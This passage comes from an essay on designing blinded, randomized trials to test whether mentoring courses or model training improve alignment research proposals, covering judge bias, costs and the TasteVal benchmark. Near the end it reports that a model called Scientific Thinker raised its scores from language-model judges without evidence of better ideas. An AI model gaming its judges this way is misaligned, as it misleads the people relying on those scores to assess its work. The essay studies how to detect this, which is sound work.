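2. The other applicants take a different course of the same length, perhaps on research engineering, and get a place in a later cohort.
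3. Everyone writes three proposals before the courses and three afterwards, under the same time limit. The problems come in two sets of similar difficulty, and a random half of each group gets the second set first.
4. Everyone may use the same AI model, and the organisers record every exchange with it.
5. An editor puts the proposals into one format and removes dates and any terms that only the course uses. The organisers mix all the proposals together.
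6. Three judges score each proposal alone, without knowing who wrote it, which group the author was in, or whether it came before or after training.

Mixing the early and late proposals matters because judges using Amabile's technique compare products with each other. If one panel scored the early proposals in January and another scored the late ones in April, both averages could be 5 out of 10 even if every student had improved.

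Giving the control group a different course matters because people may do better just from expecting to, or from receiving attention. Only 59 of the 169 creativity studies gave the control group any alternative training, and only 18 of those also assigned individuals at random and tested them before training. Sio and Lortie-Forgues found no sign that researchers had become more careful over the decades. They found only one study that had registered its plan in advance, a step that makes it harder for researchers to report just the measures that improved.

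The organisers need records of AI use because a model, like a mentor, could supply much of an idea. Learning to get better ideas out of a model is useful, but it is a different skill from having the ideas oneself. If everyone uses the same model version at both dates, an upgrade to the model can't be mistaken for a student's progress. To measure unaided skill, the organisers could have people write one of the three proposals in a supervised room without AI.

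Judges may still guess who wrote what. Zhong and colleagues describe a case in which reviewers scored research documents and guessed whether a person or a model had written each one. The reviewers gave an overall score of 25 to a human paper they thought was a model's, and 75 to a Claude Haiku 4.5 proposal they thought was a person's. The guesses may have influenced the scores, or the reviewers may have assumed that weak work came from a model. Judges in a training trial should give their scores first and then guess each author's group. If they guess right much more than half the time, the editing has failed to hide the groups.

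A large funder could afford such a trial. With 108 people per group, six proposals each and three judges per proposal, it needs 3,888 readings. At the $50 per review that Si's team paid, these would cost about $194,000, less than the ELK contest paid in prizes. Because the organisers assign places at random, they could skip the first test. They would then need 128 people per group but only 2,304 readings, costing about $115,000. Skipping the test makes sense if suitable applicants are plentiful, but if places are scarce, the more expensive version is better because it needs fewer people.

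Random assignment may be the hardest part. Mentors at MATS choose their own fellows, and some would dislike losing a favourite to a lottery. The organisers could let mentors choose some fellows freely and hold the lottery only among applicants the mentors consider about equally strong, but the study might then need several cohorts.

### Learning what the judges like

None of these precautions prevents students from learning the judges' preferences. During a course, students learn which ideas their mentors admire and which arguments their mentors consider naive. If the judges come from the same community as the mentors, a trained student can write the kind of proposal they like without having better ideas. For example, a student who noticed the apparent preference for newer and more difficult projects in *TASTE* could replace a modest proposal to test sealed answers after a week with a grand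 one to seal them for a century. Random assignment wouldn't reveal the problem because the course causes the higher scores, and hiding authors' names wouldn't help because the judges respond to the proposals themselves.

One remedy is to have both groups read the same set of earlier proposals, with the judges' scores and comments, before the final test, so that everyone can learn what the judges like. This should reduce the advantage but would not remove all of it, because people learn more from three months of conversation than from an hour of reading.

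The organisers could also use a second panel that disagrees with the mentors about what makes alignment difficult. A gain that both panels see is more convincing than one that only the mentors' allies see. However, noisier judges make any gain look smaller. A true gain of half a standard deviation will appear as 0.35 standard deviations if a panel's scores have a reliability of 0.5, and as 0.22 if their reliability is 0.2. The organisers should therefore measure each panel's reliability before concluding that students have merely learned to please one of them.

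A third check would use criticism instead of scores. Critics who aren't told which group each proposal came from could spend the same number of hours on each one, recording the flaws they find and whether the author can repair them. Students could still learn to avoid the objections critics usually raise, but that is closer to the skill the programme is meant to teach.

### Testing models in the same way

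A company that trains a model to propose alignment ideas can use much the same trial, with the model before training as the control. Testing a model has some advantages over testing a programme for people. Both versions of the model can answer the same problems, since neither remembers an earlier test, and they can write hundreds of proposals at little cost.

Suppose one model's proposals vary as much as one person's did in the earlier example, training adds the same gain, and one judge reads each proposal. The company would then need about 356 proposals from each version of the model, or 712 readings in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. At half an hour per reading, experts would spend 356 hours judging the proposals, which would cost far more than generating them.

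The calculation assumes that the proposals are independent, but most of the model's rough ideas in the first study by Si and colleagues were near-duplicates. If a model writes 356 variations on 20 ideas, judging them all will tell the company very little about the quality of the model's next idea. The company should use many different problems and take only a few proposals from each.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) shows how easily a model can be tested repeatedly and why the number of problems matters. It measures one part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and learn from the results. A model or a human expert receives a machine-learning problem and describes experiments, and a separate AI model writes all the code so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. A computer then scores the solution on data that the model or expert has not seen, so the benchmark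 doesn't need judges' opinions.

The team recruited 24 human experts for eight problems and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. It ran each model six times per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, reaching a given score 2.3 times as fast as the experts in computing time, at about a thirtieth of the average cost. But the margin of error on that speedup runs from 1.15 to 4.37, even with 42 attempts. The model refused one problem, so those attempts covered only seven, and more attempts at the same seven could not show how it would do on others.

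*TasteVal* gives the researcher the problem, so it doesn't test the ability to choose one. It also works only where a computer can score the result. For conceptual proposals, a company still needs judges, and a model can learn their preferences much faster than a student can. Scientific Thinker learned to get higher scores from language-model judges, but there was no evidence that its ideas were better. The final test should therefore use people whose ratings weren't used in training.

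Even a clear result would apply only to the model the company tested. Training the same model again from a different random starting point may produce a model that behaves differently. To find out whether the training method works, the company would have to train several copies and treat each one as a separate participant. Generating more proposals from a single copy would not be enough.
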